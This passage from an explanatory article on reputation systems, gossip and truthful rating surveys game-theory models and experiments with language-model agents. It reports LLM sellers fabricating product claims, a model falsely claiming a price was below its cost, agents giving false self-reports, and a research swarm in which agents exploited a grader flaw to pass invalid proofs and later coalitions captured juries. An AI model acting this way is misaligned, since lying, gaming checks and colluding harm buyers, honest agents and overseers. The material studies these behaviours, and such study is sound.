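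The tolerance also leaves room for some lying. In this example, the five-star seller could mislead one buyer in six and still keep its complaint rate at 7.5%. A seller can mislead more buyers when fewer of those misled complain. Yang and colleagues calculate that a seller exploiting the tolerance perfectly would mislead 2.3% of buyers in their standard setting, and 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. Language models instructed to exploit the tolerance claimed too much and lost their ratings.

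A stricter rule would catch more lies. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) analyses cheap talk with an imperfect lie detector and proves that detectors designed to catch most lies encourage more honesty than those designed to avoid false alarms. But false alarms weaken the incentive to be honest, as in the seller example, and CARP favours avoiding them.

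CARP doesn't require knowing whether any particular claim is true, but it depends on assumptions about buyers and sellers. The platform can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, but only if nearly honest sellers are common. It can't observe how many misled buyers stay silent, so it has to assume a value for λ.

### Sellers who lied until it cost them

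Yang and colleagues tested CARP on sellers run by four language models: GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. All are much less capable than the best current models. Each seller saw some of a product's true attributes and wrote a listing, which could include other claims.

Telling sellers to list only genuine attributes had little effect. When they were under pressure to beat their competitors, 63% to 80% of the claims they added were false. But their instructions conflicted, and one version of the competitive prompt also told them to "ignore generic disclaimers", which they could have taken to cover the request for honesty.

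In a separate six-round test, sellers saw their own ratings and sales. In the no-penalty arm, ratings stayed high whatever the sellers claimed, and the sellers kept fabricating. Adding the penalty barely changed their behaviour, even though false claims now reduced their sales. Fabrication fell sharply only when sellers also received a reflection prompt, a short note shown after their rating dropped. With both the penalty and the prompt, the share of added claims that were false was about 60 percentage points lower for Llama and Gemma than it was for unpenalised sellers who received an unrelated note at the same times. It was 17 and 34 points lower for the other two models.

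Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, but the evidence is weak. The note told the seller that its last change was hurting its sales and that it should reverse that change. Although the note didn't mention honesty, a seller could follow the instruction without caring about sales. Every seller that received the note was also penalized, so the test can't separate self-interest from obedience.

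The note worked better than a general warning. When the prompt explained in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, about half of the added claims were still false. The basic note had to appear repeatedly, because sellers went back to fabricating once their ratings recovered. A version that stayed in the prompt after the first drop in ratings kept them more honest.

The seller's inequality assumes that the seller responds to the difference in payoffs, and these results show that this does not always hold. In a population that evolves by payoff, penalised liars become rarer even if none of them understands why. A language-model agent with fixed weights has to work out that its false claims caused its lost sales, and these sellers rarely did so without help.

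The penalty can still protect buyers from a seller that never learns, because a liar with a poor rating makes fewer sales. Honest sellers kept all of their sales under CARP, 91% under a strong penalty with no tolerance or multiplier, and 89% under CARP without the tolerance.

### Revealing what a deal is worth

More transparency doesn't always improve a market. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten recent language models in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent named one price, without discussion. In one condition, agents knew how the buyers ranked by how much they valued the item and how the sellers ranked by cost. In the other, they knew everyone's exact values and costs.

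Full disclosure reduced the total gains from trade for nine of the ten models. Gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1% with Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97.4% to 62.1% with xAI's Grok 4.7. The auction still matched buyers and sellers who could benefit from trading, but the buyers bid less than the sellers asked. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. If both know this, the seller may ask for 70 and the buyer may offer 50, so they don't trade and a possible gain of 40 is lost.

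Agents in the auctions made offers but no claims, so the auctions measured efficiency rather than honesty. Full disclosure also had mixed effects when agents bartered goods, reducing total gains for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raising them for Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten types of goods instead of two, exact valuations helped nine of the ten models, probably because good exchanges were harder to find.

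Disclosing valuations can prevent lies about them. In one negotiation, the seller (Claude Sonnet 5) had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer (GPT-5.1) valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had noted a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The buyer took the claim as evidence that the cost was above 25. The seller later rejected 26 as well, so both ended up with nothing. If the buyer had known the cost, the lie would not have deceived it.

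Erdogan and colleagues scored each negotiation from 0 for no agreement to 100 for an equal split. Knowing the exact figures, rather than only that a profitable price existed, raised these two models' average score by 60 points when the possible gain from a deal was small but lowered it by 25 points when the gain was large.

Revealing conduct works differently because it attaches consequences to something an agent chose to do. A seller who describes its goods truthfully has little to lose if buyers learn their true quality. But even an honest agent can lose when others learn its valuation. A buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000 has deceived nobody, yet a seller who knows the higher figure can demand it.

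Exact valuations can still help agents find a good deal if the agents give them to a mediator rather than to each other. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in the bartering game, using a mediator that proposed exchanges to maximise the total gain. When the mediator knew both sides' exact valuations, the agents achieved close to the maximum. When the agents bargained directly, they did better knowing only how the other side ranked the goods than knowing its exact valuations.

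## Reputation among strangers

The threat to stop trading with a liar does not deter lying if the two agents would never have met again. Among strangers, third parties who learn of the lie have to penalize the liar. Indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others, relies on this kind of third-party response. Most research on it measures cooperation rather than honesty, but the same mechanism can deter lying if a false claim enters an agent's record and drives away future partners, as a refusal to help does.

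### The donation game and image scoring

The standard model is the donation game. Two agents meet once, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up c so that the recipient gains a larger benefit b, or refuse. Agents take both roles over time, always with new partners. Everyone would be better off if all donors helped, but each donor keeps c by refusing.

In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a rule called image scoring. Helping raises an agent's score, refusing lowers it, and donors help only recipients with good scores. Take a simple version in which the score reflects only the agent's last donation and agents alternate between the two roles. Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, and suppose that donors who don't know it help. Refusing saves c now, but with probability q it costs the agent b when it is next a recipient. Helping therefore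 pays if

q > c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 5, an agent gains by helping if donors know the record more than 20% of the time. This assumes that an agent can't shed a bad record by taking a new name.

A donor that meets a defector does better to help it whenever q is above c/b. If q = 0.5, for example, refusing saves the donor 1 but lowers its own score, which loses it 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average. The condition that makes helping worthwhile therefore also makes it a mistake to punish those who don't help. Agents that help everybody then earn more than agents that discriminate, and once they are common, defectors can exploit them. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2015) describes the result as a cycle in which defection is as likely as cooperation.

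*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable if donors sometimes fail to help when they meant to. Suppose everybody knows every record and 1% of attempts to help fail. A failure gives a well-meaning donor a bad score. The next agent asked to help that donor refuses and gets a bad score too. The share of agents with good scores shrinks by 1% each round and halves after 69 rounds.

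### Justified refusals

The economist Robert Sugden had already described a rule that avoids this problem. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (2016) explains that everybody starts in good standing, and an agent loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing. Refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't affect the agent's own standing. In the numerical example, a donor who meets a defector now keeps 1 by refusing and loses nothing, while a donor who meets a recipient in good standing still gives up 1 to protect 2.5. Mistakes no longer spread either. If 1% of attempts to help fail and agents can recover their standing by helping a recipient in good standing, about 99% of agents are in good standing at any time.

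Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for such rules systematically. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) defines a social norm as an assessment rule, which updates reputations, combined with an action rule, which determines whom donors help. If reputations are either good or bad, the assessment rule covers eight situations and the action rule four, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 norms. According to *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* (2021), only eight sustain cooperation and resist both unconditional defectors and rare alternative strategies. Under these "leading eight", average payoffs stay close to the maximum of b − c, even with some errors and when b is only slightly larger than c.

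| Donor's act | New reputation under image scoring | New reputation under the leading eight |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad |
| Good donor refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good |
| Good donor helps a bad recipient | Good | Depends on the norm |
| Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Good | Depends on the norm |
| Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Depends on the norm |

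The repair works only if observers recognise a justified refusal. Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, warns that punishers may lose reputation if others misread their intent. People also may not judge refusals as the theory requires. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, gave participants everyday scenarios and found that they rated justified refusals as neither good nor bad.

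An agent can also lie about why it refused. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models people who fail to contribute to a common project, some because of real hardship and others who only pretend to have had it. Observers then decide whether to trust people with a plausible excuse. An observer loses c by trusting someone and gains b if that person repays the trust, so trusting makes sense only if at least a share c/b of the people with such an excuse would repay.

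Suppose c/b is 1/2, hardship strikes 20% of the time, and 70% of people would repay trust. If 10% of people without hardship shirk, and a tenth of those shirkers have a false excuse accepted, then 67% of the excused would repay. If 25% shirk and 45% of them are falsely excused, the figure drops to 48%, which is below c/b, so observers should stop accepting excuses. A rule that judges only the act, such as image scoring, can then protect cooperation, but it also pushes some people to contribute when doing so hurts them more than it helps everyone else.

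### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that reputations are public, as if a central authority recorded them. If agents judge for themselves, a single error can start a chain of disagreements, even when they all follow the same norm. Suppose Ann mistakes one of Bob's donations for a refusal. She later refuses to help him and considers this justified. Carol saw Bob donate and considers him good, so she thinks worse of Ann for refusing him. If Carol then refuses to help Ann, anyone who shares Ann's opinion of Bob will think worse of Carol.

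Christian Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2018 that such disagreements can undermine cooperation under the leading eight norms. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, cite the stronger result that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if agents' opinions are statistically independent. Populations may split into subgroups that rarely help each other, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023).

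That paper's remedy is to replace the labels "good" and "bad" with finer scores, so that one mistake doesn't ruin a reputation. Suppose each observer misreads 5% of acts. If one apparent refusal is enough for a bad reputation, two observers of the same helpful donor disagree 9.5% of the time. If it takes two apparent refusals in a row, they disagree only about 0.5% of the time. But an agent could then refuse every second request and keep its good reputation.

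*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) considers two forms of leniency: donors sometimes help agents they think are bad, and observers sometimes overlook a bad act. Occasional help can end a feud like the one between Ann and Bob. Overlooking bad acts at random is riskier, because different observers will excuse different agents and so disagree more.

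Agents can also pool their observations. If five observers each misread 5% of acts independently, their majority view is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. This requires the observers to report truthfully, and they may have reasons to lie.

### Agents that learn their own reputation rules

In these models, agents already know what a good reputation is. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that had to learn this. Each agent gives every other agent a score between −1 and 1 and shares its scores with its neighbours in a network. One part of the agent revises the scores after hearing from neighbours, another revises them after playing, and a third chooses whether to cooperate. All three learn from the game's rewards alone, without being told that a high score is good.

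In groups of ten, with c = 0.3 and b = 0.5, agents cooperated 72.6% of the time on a network with a few highly connected hubs. Agents trained with a standard algorithm and no reputation modules settled on defection even in an easier game with c = 0.1. But the learned cooperation was fragile. With the same number of training steps, it fell to 39.8% in groups of 30 and 33.6% in groups of 60, possibly because gossip took longer to reach everyone. Cooperation also fell to 38% when all scores started at 1 instead of 0, and to 47% when agents could manipulate the scores they shared.

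In groups where every agent was connected to every other, some populations learned a strange convention in which an agent that helped a partner lowered that partner's score by about 1, and an agent that refused raised it by about 1. Agents helped partners with scores above −0.3 and refused those with scores below −0.6. Two agents that start at 0 therefore help each other and lower each other's scores, then refuse each other and raise them again. They earn 0.2 in one round and nothing in the next, which is half of what they would earn by always cooperating.

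Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would be harmless in itself. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) describes "antidiscriminators", which help only agents with bad reputations. A population of antidiscriminators that labelled helpful agents "bad" would behave just like one that used image scoring.

In the convention that Song and colleagues found, by contrast, an agent's opinion of its partner depends on what the agent itself did. They call the convention a Nash equilibrium because an agent gains nothing by refusing once and then returning to it. But under the rule they describe, an agent alternates between helping and refusing whatever its partner does. A partner that always refused would receive 0.5 every other round and average 0.25, compared with 0.1 for following the convention. The reputation scores in this case don't deter defection, so they wouldn't deter lying either.

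Wu and Silva fixed the rule for judging others and varied how far gossip travelled. Fifteen agents played the prisoner's dilemma at tables of five, with new tables every round. An agent thought better of those who cooperated and worse of those who defected while it was cooperating. It then averaged its opinions with those of agents within a set distance. Agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds however far the gossip travelled, while agents without reputations consistently defected.

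Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation directly to its reward, so their result doesn't show that a good reputation would benefit an agent without that added term. Among cooperators, defecting raises an agent's payoff from 2 to 3, but a persistent defector's reputation could fall from 1 to −1, which lowers its reward by 2. Defection would therefore reduce its total reward even if no other agent reacted to its bad reputation.

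How widely gossip spread mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples that stop growing back if a patch is stripped bare. Agents with reputations averaged more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 without reputations. Sharing opinions across the whole population brought the largest harvests but made them less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that everybody targeted agents with bad reputations, since agents could temporarily remove one another from play.

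### Gossip between language models

Language-model agents can use the existing meanings of praise and criticism, so they don't have to invent a convention. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-interested models would use public gossip to sustain cooperation. In its system, ALIGN, the recipient of each donation or refusal posts a public message about the donor.

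They first analysed a donation game in which no two agents meet twice. If the agents know which round is last, the only equilibrium that holds at every stage is for everybody to refuse, for the same reason as in repeated dealings with a known end. Without a known end, refusal is still the only equilibrium if nobody but the recipient sees what the donor did. Public gossip makes cooperation possible. An agent that helps in its turns as donor and receives help in between can expect

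−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

A known defector gets a payoff of zero, so helping is worthwhile if δ is at least c/b. Everyone refusing to help is also an equilibrium, for instance when everyone ignores the gossip.

The strategy in Zhu and colleagues' proof repeats the flaw in image scoring. Recipients report every refusal, and donors refuse anyone with such a report. A donor who punishes a defector therefore loses all future help and would do better to help the defector. Sugden's standing rule would fix the proof, because the public log shows who was already in bad standing. Witnesses in the proof also have no positive reason to tell the truth, because their payoffs don't depend on what they report.

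In the experiments, nine agents running on the same model played 36 rounds with c = 1, b = 5 and δ = 0.99. One pair met each round, so each agent was a donor only four times. The table shows how often donors helped. The last two columns show the results when donors could also post their own account of what they had done, true or false.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip and self-reports | True self-reports |
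|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 71% | 90% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 22% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 94% | 97% |

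Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models, but not always because of the incentives. GPT-4o Mini kept helping even when the last round was known, and it helped every time at δ = 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2. At the same δ, DeepSeek's reasoning version never helped and o4-mini helped only 1% of the time. These two models followed the theory closely, but their instructions stated that gossip might affect how others treated them later, so they didn't have to learn the value of a reputation from experience.

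The agents also needed a shared understanding of what the gossip meant. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 and nobody had explained the signals, o4-mini's cooperation dropped to 20%. It rose to 99% once the agents knew that 1 meant approval.

Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always refused to help and never gossiped. The other agents helped it less often as reports of its refusals accumulated. In another test, two colluding defectors praised each other and posted false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

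Some false messages came from ordinary agents. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating after the donor had refused to help it, and a Qwen agent accused a helpful donor of defecting. Neither agent obviously gained from its false message, so these look more like errors than lies.

Self-reports are a better test of honesty, because a donor that refuses has a reason to claim that it helped. Allowing them reduced average cooperation across the eight models from 86% to 58%, with the largest drops in Llama, Qwen and Kimi. The honesty figures in the table partly measure cooperation, since a donor that helped has no reason to lie. DeepSeek's reasoning version always told the truth, but it also never refused. Llama helped in 15% of rounds and told the truth in 15%, which is consistent with always claiming to have helped. Qwen never helped and admitted about a third of its refusals.

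The groups that lied most also earned least, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that lying was short-sighted. But all nine agents in a group ran on the same model, so low earnings may only show that agents do badly when nobody helps. Testing whether lying raises an agent's own earnings would require comparing a lone liar with honest agents in the same group.

### Permission to lie

Bhandary and colleagues tested a record of truthfulness in their game of announced attacks and combined it with permission to lie. Agents in this game also built industry and armies, and everybody lost if the shared resource ran out. The table shows the average share of agents that survived and the share of the resource that remained at the end.

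| | No record of truthfulness | Record of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to lie | 26% survived, 40% of stock left | 32% survived, 54% of stock left |
| Permission to lie | 40% survived, 46% of stock left | 47% survived, 61% of stock left |

The record also reduced the share of runs in which the stock ran out from 13% to zero.

Allowing agents to lie raised their survival, even though attacks also rose, from 312–321 per run to about 345. Most of the additional lies were diversions, in which an agent names one target and attacks another. Diversions doubled from 17% to 34% of announcements, while empty threats rose less.

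Diversions and empty threats therefore accompanied the higher survival, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused it. A diversion is harder to see as beneficial than an empty threat, which leaves its supposed victim unharmed, because the real victim of a diversion gets no warning. The rules of combat may explain part of the effect on the shared stock, because fighting destroys soldiers on both sides and large armies use up the stock, but they wouldn't explain why more agents survived. Permitting lies also changed the agents' instructions, which could have affected their decisions about production and defence as well as their announcements.

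A larger share of agents survived in groups that made no announcements (65%) than in groups where agents could lie. But the stock ran out in 40% of runs without announcements, compared with 7% of runs with them. The 65% must therefore include agents that no rival had eliminated by the time the stock ran out. Otherwise it could not exceed 60%, the share of those runs in which the stock lasted.

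## Keeping ratings and gossip truthful

Reputation deters a lie only if other agents hear about it from someone truthful. An agent reporting on another's conduct may also want to lie, to protect a friend or ruin a rival. A reputation for accurate reporting would discourage this, but then other agents have to report on the reporters, and those reports could be false too.

### How false reports undermine cooperation

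In the donation game, helping pays only if q, the chance that donors know a recipient's record, is above c/b. False reports lower q. If each reputation is wrong with probability μ, a helper looks good with probability 1 − μ and a defector with probability μ, so

q = 1 − 2μ.

With c = 1 and b = 5, agents still gain by helping when almost 40% of reputations are wrong. Gossip can quickly push the error rate past 40%, because honest agents repeat false reports they believe. Suppose a fifth of gossipers reverse every reputation they pass on. After a reputation passes through three gossipers, q is 0.6³ = 0.22, just above the threshold of 0.2. After a fourth, q is 0.13, and agents no longer gain by helping.

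*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) models 100 agents whose reporting strategies evolve. Each agent keeps a private list of reputations. Between games, agents ask one another about third parties and adopt the answers. An agent can report honestly, call everyone good, call everyone bad, or reverse every reputation. At the start, 80% of agents report honestly and 80% help only recipients with good reputations.

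The researchers tested four norms that differ only in how they judge a donor that meets a recipient rated bad. The table shows the number of runs, out of 1,700, in which cooperation survived for 10,000 generations.

| Norm | Donor that meets a bad recipient becomes | 80% honest at start | 90% honest at start | 80% honest, harsher punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | Good, whatever it does | 96 | 107 | not tested |
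| Shunning | Bad, whatever it does | 89 | 105 | 120 |
| Scoring | Good only if it helps | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stern judging | Good only if it refuses | 0 | 0 | not tested |

Even the best result is only about 7% of runs. The table measures cooperation, but Számadó and colleagues' explanation concerns honesty. Gossipers never met their listeners again and lost nothing by reporting, so neither true nor false reports affected their payoff. They therefore had no reason to be accurate, and the mix of reporting strategies drifted at random until too many reputations were wrong and cooperation collapsed. Because the false reports gained the gossipers nothing, they weren't lies under the payoff-based definition.

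The simulations don't show exactly how much damage the false reports did. In each cell, 100 of the runs had b equal to c, where helping can't produce a net gain even with perfect information. All three scenarios also allowed false reports, so we can't tell how long cooperation would have lasted in the same population with honest gossip.

In experiments with people, gossip often increases cooperation. Számadó and colleagues argue that players in these experiments had no incentive to gossip falsely, or faced only the threat of gossip. They cite evidence that when people's interests conflict, gossip often serves as "verbal aggression" against rivals.

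### Shared interests and cross-checking

Shared payoffs discourage false reports just as they discourage other lies. Suppose a dishonest seller pays a reviewer 1 for a recommendation, and a buyer who follows it loses 4. If the reviewer bears more than a quarter of the buyer's loss, perhaps because the two work for the same firm, the reviewer does better by giving an honest warning. Strangers usually have no such stake in each other's success.

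Listeners can also compare reports with their own experience, as most of the language models in the ALIGN experiments did when two colluders spread false criticism. Számadó and colleagues describe a model by Nakamaru and Kawata in which defectors lied about their own reputations. Cooperative strategies could resist these liars when agents interacted often enough to check what they heard, but the liars spread when interactions were few.

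An agent can check another's gossip only if the two have dealt with some of the same sellers. If each has dealt with ten sellers out of 30, they will have about three in common. In a market of 1,000 sellers, the chance that they share even one is only about one in ten. Cross-checking is also weak against selective liars. A gossiper that reverses every report will soon contradict something the listener knows, but one that lies only about its main rival will go undetected unless the listener has dealt with that rival.

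### Rating the raters

Odouard and Price (2022), in *Tit for Tattling*, worked out how a reputation system could also keep its own reports honest. In their basic model, agents play the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each round, then tag that partner "good" or "bad" for its next partner to see. An agent's payoff depends on its own tag, not on the tags it gives, so false tags again carry no penalty.

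Their solution is to judge agents' reports as well. In each round, an agent plays the game with probability 1 − p and otherwise observes another agent. The observer tags that agent "good" if it agrees with the agent's report, and "bad" if it disagrees or the agent stayed silent. Observers may themselves be observed, so no level of reporting is exempt. These chains are usually short. At p = 0.1, an agent has an average of 0.11 observers above it, but no agent can be sure that it is unobserved.

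A false report costs the reporter an average of

p · s · (1 − 2e) · b

in lost help. Here s = (1 − p)/(1 − p + p²) is the chance that a tag lasts until the agent's next game, and e is the combined rate of errors in tagging and in acting on tags. Refusing to help a good partner saves c but loses (1 − p) · s · (1 − 2e) · b. With b = 5, c = 1, p = 0.1 and a 1% rate for each kind of error, a false report loses 0.47 and a refusal loses 4.27, so neither pays.

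Too much checking of reports would undermine cooperation. An observer's tag replaces the one that recorded how the agent played, so the more often observers judge reports, the less often an agent suffers for refusing to help. With these numbers, refusing is the better strategy once p is above about 0.6.

Occasional mistakes make the system more stable. Without them, every agent has a good tag, and an agent that would help defectors looks the same as one that wouldn't. Indiscriminate helpers could then spread by chance and, as under image scoring, allow defectors to invade. Mistakes give a few agents bad tags, so indiscriminate helpers can be identified when they help those agents.

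The result depends on false reports having no direct benefit. Odouard and Price note that smearing others is pointless in their model, because only an agent's own reputation affects its payoff. In a market, ruining a rival's reputation can bring in the rival's customers. At p = 0.1, a sender would gain overall from any false report worth more than 0.47 to it. Raising p to 0.5 would increase that limit to 1.60 but also cut the loss from refusing to help to 1.60. The proof also starts with a population that already follows the norm, so it shows that honest reporting is stable but not that it can spread when rare.

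### Paying raters to agree

Observers in that model can tell whether a report is accurate, but on many platforms nobody can. Peer prediction deals with this by paying raters according to how their reports compare with those of other raters.

Suppose half of all sellers are good and each buyer judges a seller correctly 80% of the time. The platform asks two buyers to rate the same seller and pays each of them 1 if their ratings match. A buyer with a good impression thinks there is an 80% chance that the seller is good. If the other buyer is truthful, that buyer will say "good" with probability

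0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Telling the truth therefore earns 0.68 on average, while lying earns 0.32. The figures are the same for a buyer with a bad impression. Honest rating is a Nash equilibrium, even though the platform never learns which sellers are good.

But two raters who always say "good" match every time. Each earns 1 without examining anything, and neither gains by changing its rating alone.

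Raters can all end up giving the same rating, whatever the quality, without conspiring. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses raters whose impressions of quality are finer than the two ratings available, so each rater needs a cut-off for "good". If the cut-off is slightly too low, most ratings are "good", and a rater with a borderline case does better by also saying "good". The cut-off then falls further, until the ratings carry no information.

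Paying buyers simply for agreeing can also discourage honesty when one answer is much more common than the other. If 90% of sellers are good, a buyer with a bad impression should still expect the other buyer to say "good" 62% of the time, so lying earns 0.62 on average and telling the truth earns 0.38.

*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) corrects for this by paying more for agreement on less common answers. In a simple version, a match pays 1 divided by the answer's frequency. Truthful buyers in this example say "good" 74% of the time, so matching on "good" pays 1.35 and matching on "bad" pays 3.85. A buyer with a bad impression earns 1.48 on average by telling the truth and 0.83 by lying.

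Everyone giving the same answer is still an equilibrium, because a rater who deviates has nobody to match. Whether this pays better than honesty depends on how the platform sets the frequencies. If it keeps them fixed, raters who all say "bad" earn 3.85 each. If it recalculates them from the ratings it receives, an answer that everyone gives has a frequency of 1 and pays only 1, while honest raters average 1.17.

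Other scoring rules are also designed to make collusion less attractive. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), agents report in turn, and the market pays each one for improving on the previous report, as measured against a later one. If all the reports are identical, every agent after the first earns zero. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proved that when raters can have only two impressions, a modified form of peer prediction pays them more in the honest equilibrium than in any other. Such rules give raters a reason to prefer the honest equilibrium, but learning agents that start in a dishonest one may stay there.

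If a platform can verify some ratings, it may do better not to pay raters for agreement at all. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016) shows that, under one mechanism that pays for agreement, raters who all give the same report earn at least as much as honest ones if examining an item takes no effort and nobody checks the ratings.

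Suppose half of sellers are good, as in the example, and an examiner checks a tenth of the ratings and pays B for each correct one. With no other payment, honest raters average 0.08B per rating and colluders who always say "good" average 0.05B, so honest raters earn more for any positive B. If unchecked ratings also earn 1 for agreement, honest raters average 0.61 + 0.08B and colluders average 0.90 + 0.05B, so honest raters earn more only if B is above 9.6.

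### Retaliation on eBay

Raters may also stay silent or exaggerate because the agent they rate can retaliate. Until 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, and the site published each rating immediately. In *Engineering Trust* (2012), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels analysed 700,000 transactions from this period.

Both sides left ratings in about 460,000 of the trades. The seller's rating was problematic, meaning negative, neutral or later withdrawn, in 60% of cases where the buyer's was too, but in less than 0.1% of cases where the buyer's was positive. The timing suggests retaliation, although some trades will have disappointed both sides. The seller rated second in more than 85% of the pairs where both ratings were problematic. Sellers who left a negative rating typically left it within a day of receiving a negative one, but about three days after receiving a positive one.

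Retaliation mattered to buyers because many of them also sold on the site, and a single score combined their ratings in both roles. Two-thirds of rated users had a perfect record. Yet Dellarocas and Wood, cited by Bolton and colleagues, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of transactions. If most of those buyers said nothing, a seller was far less likely to be exposed publicly than to have a buyer notice a problem.

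Mutual rating also had a benefit, because sellers who rated first encouraged satisfied buyers to respond. A redesign that ended retaliation could therefore reduce the number of honest positive ratings.

Bolton and colleagues considered two changes. The first was to hide both ratings until each side had submitted one or the deadline had passed. MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, already did this. Buyers there left problematic ratings 18.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% on the American site, although differences in trading habits or postal services could explain some of the gap. When RentACoder, a market for programming work, began hiding ratings in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Programmers received fewer ratings, and the average rating did not change significantly.

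The second option was to keep the old ratings and add detailed ratings of sellers, which only buyers could give and sellers could not see. eBay adopted this version in 2007. To compare the options, Bolton and colleagues ran simulated auctions in which sellers could cheat but buyers could not, and varied only the feedback rules. *Engineering Trust* reports that changing how feedback flowed led to more accurate reputations, more trust and more efficient trade. These gains came from making honest criticism safer, and none of the rules penalised false ratings.

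### Objections without enforcement

Somebody also has to act on accurate reports. In September 2026, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described what happened when nobody did. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the researchers had 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents work on 71 mathematical problems. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect and reject false proofs. Agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library of accepted proofs.

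In the first 57 minutes, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader that let it get an invalid proof accepted. Accepted proofs went straight into the library, where other agents could copy the method. Within another 27 minutes, they had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Fourteen agents cheated, five of them after hesitating, and 24 objected. The other 62 never noticed. Objectors warned their peers and filed bug reports, and some stopped work in protest. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody monitored the complaints channel and the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it or penalise its author.

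Cheating also harmed honest agents directly. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that each problem closed permanently once an agent submitted an accepted answer, so any agent still working on a real proof lost its chance of credit. After watching others cheat without consequence, one agent wrote that the warning appeared to be "a bluff". In terms of the seller's inequality, the cheaters were easy to detect but had nothing to lose.

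Unlike the gossipers in the 2016 model, the objectors reported accurately even though they gained nothing by it. The ban on cheating in their instructions may partly explain this. The shared library spread the cheating method but also allowed objectors to find the evidence. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, though all the agents in the swarm used the same underlying model.

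### Juries of agents

DeepMind's follow-up, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* (2026), gave agents the power to impose penalties. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* describes more than 200 simulations that used the same 71 problems and mostly newer Gemini 4 models. When agents could use juries to retract proofs and expel offenders, they removed every fraudulent proof and every agent responsible, without penalising any honest agent. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another. Without these powers, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, so the newer models weren't simply more honest.

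The juries failed when about half of the agents formed a dishonest coalition. The coalition could take over peer juries and use them to expel honest agents. Juries independent of the other agents, and juries of designated "police" agents, resisted the coalition better.

A coalition of that size is dangerous because it can often control juries. Suppose 15 jurors, drawn at random from a large population, decide by majority. A coalition with 30% of the population would hold a majority on 5% of juries, while one with 50% would hold a majority on half of them. Using larger juries would make control by the 30% coalition rarer but wouldn't protect against the 50% coalition. Each time a jury controlled by the coalition expels an honest agent, the coalition's share of future juries also grows.

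Mathematical proofs are an unusually easy case for a jury because a juror can check a proof without trusting whoever reported it. A jury deciding whether a seller misdescribed a service may have only the two sides' accounts. It also matters whether assembling half of the population requires persuading many separate agents, or whether one party can do it alone by registering enough Sybil identities.

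## Choosing partners and keeping identities

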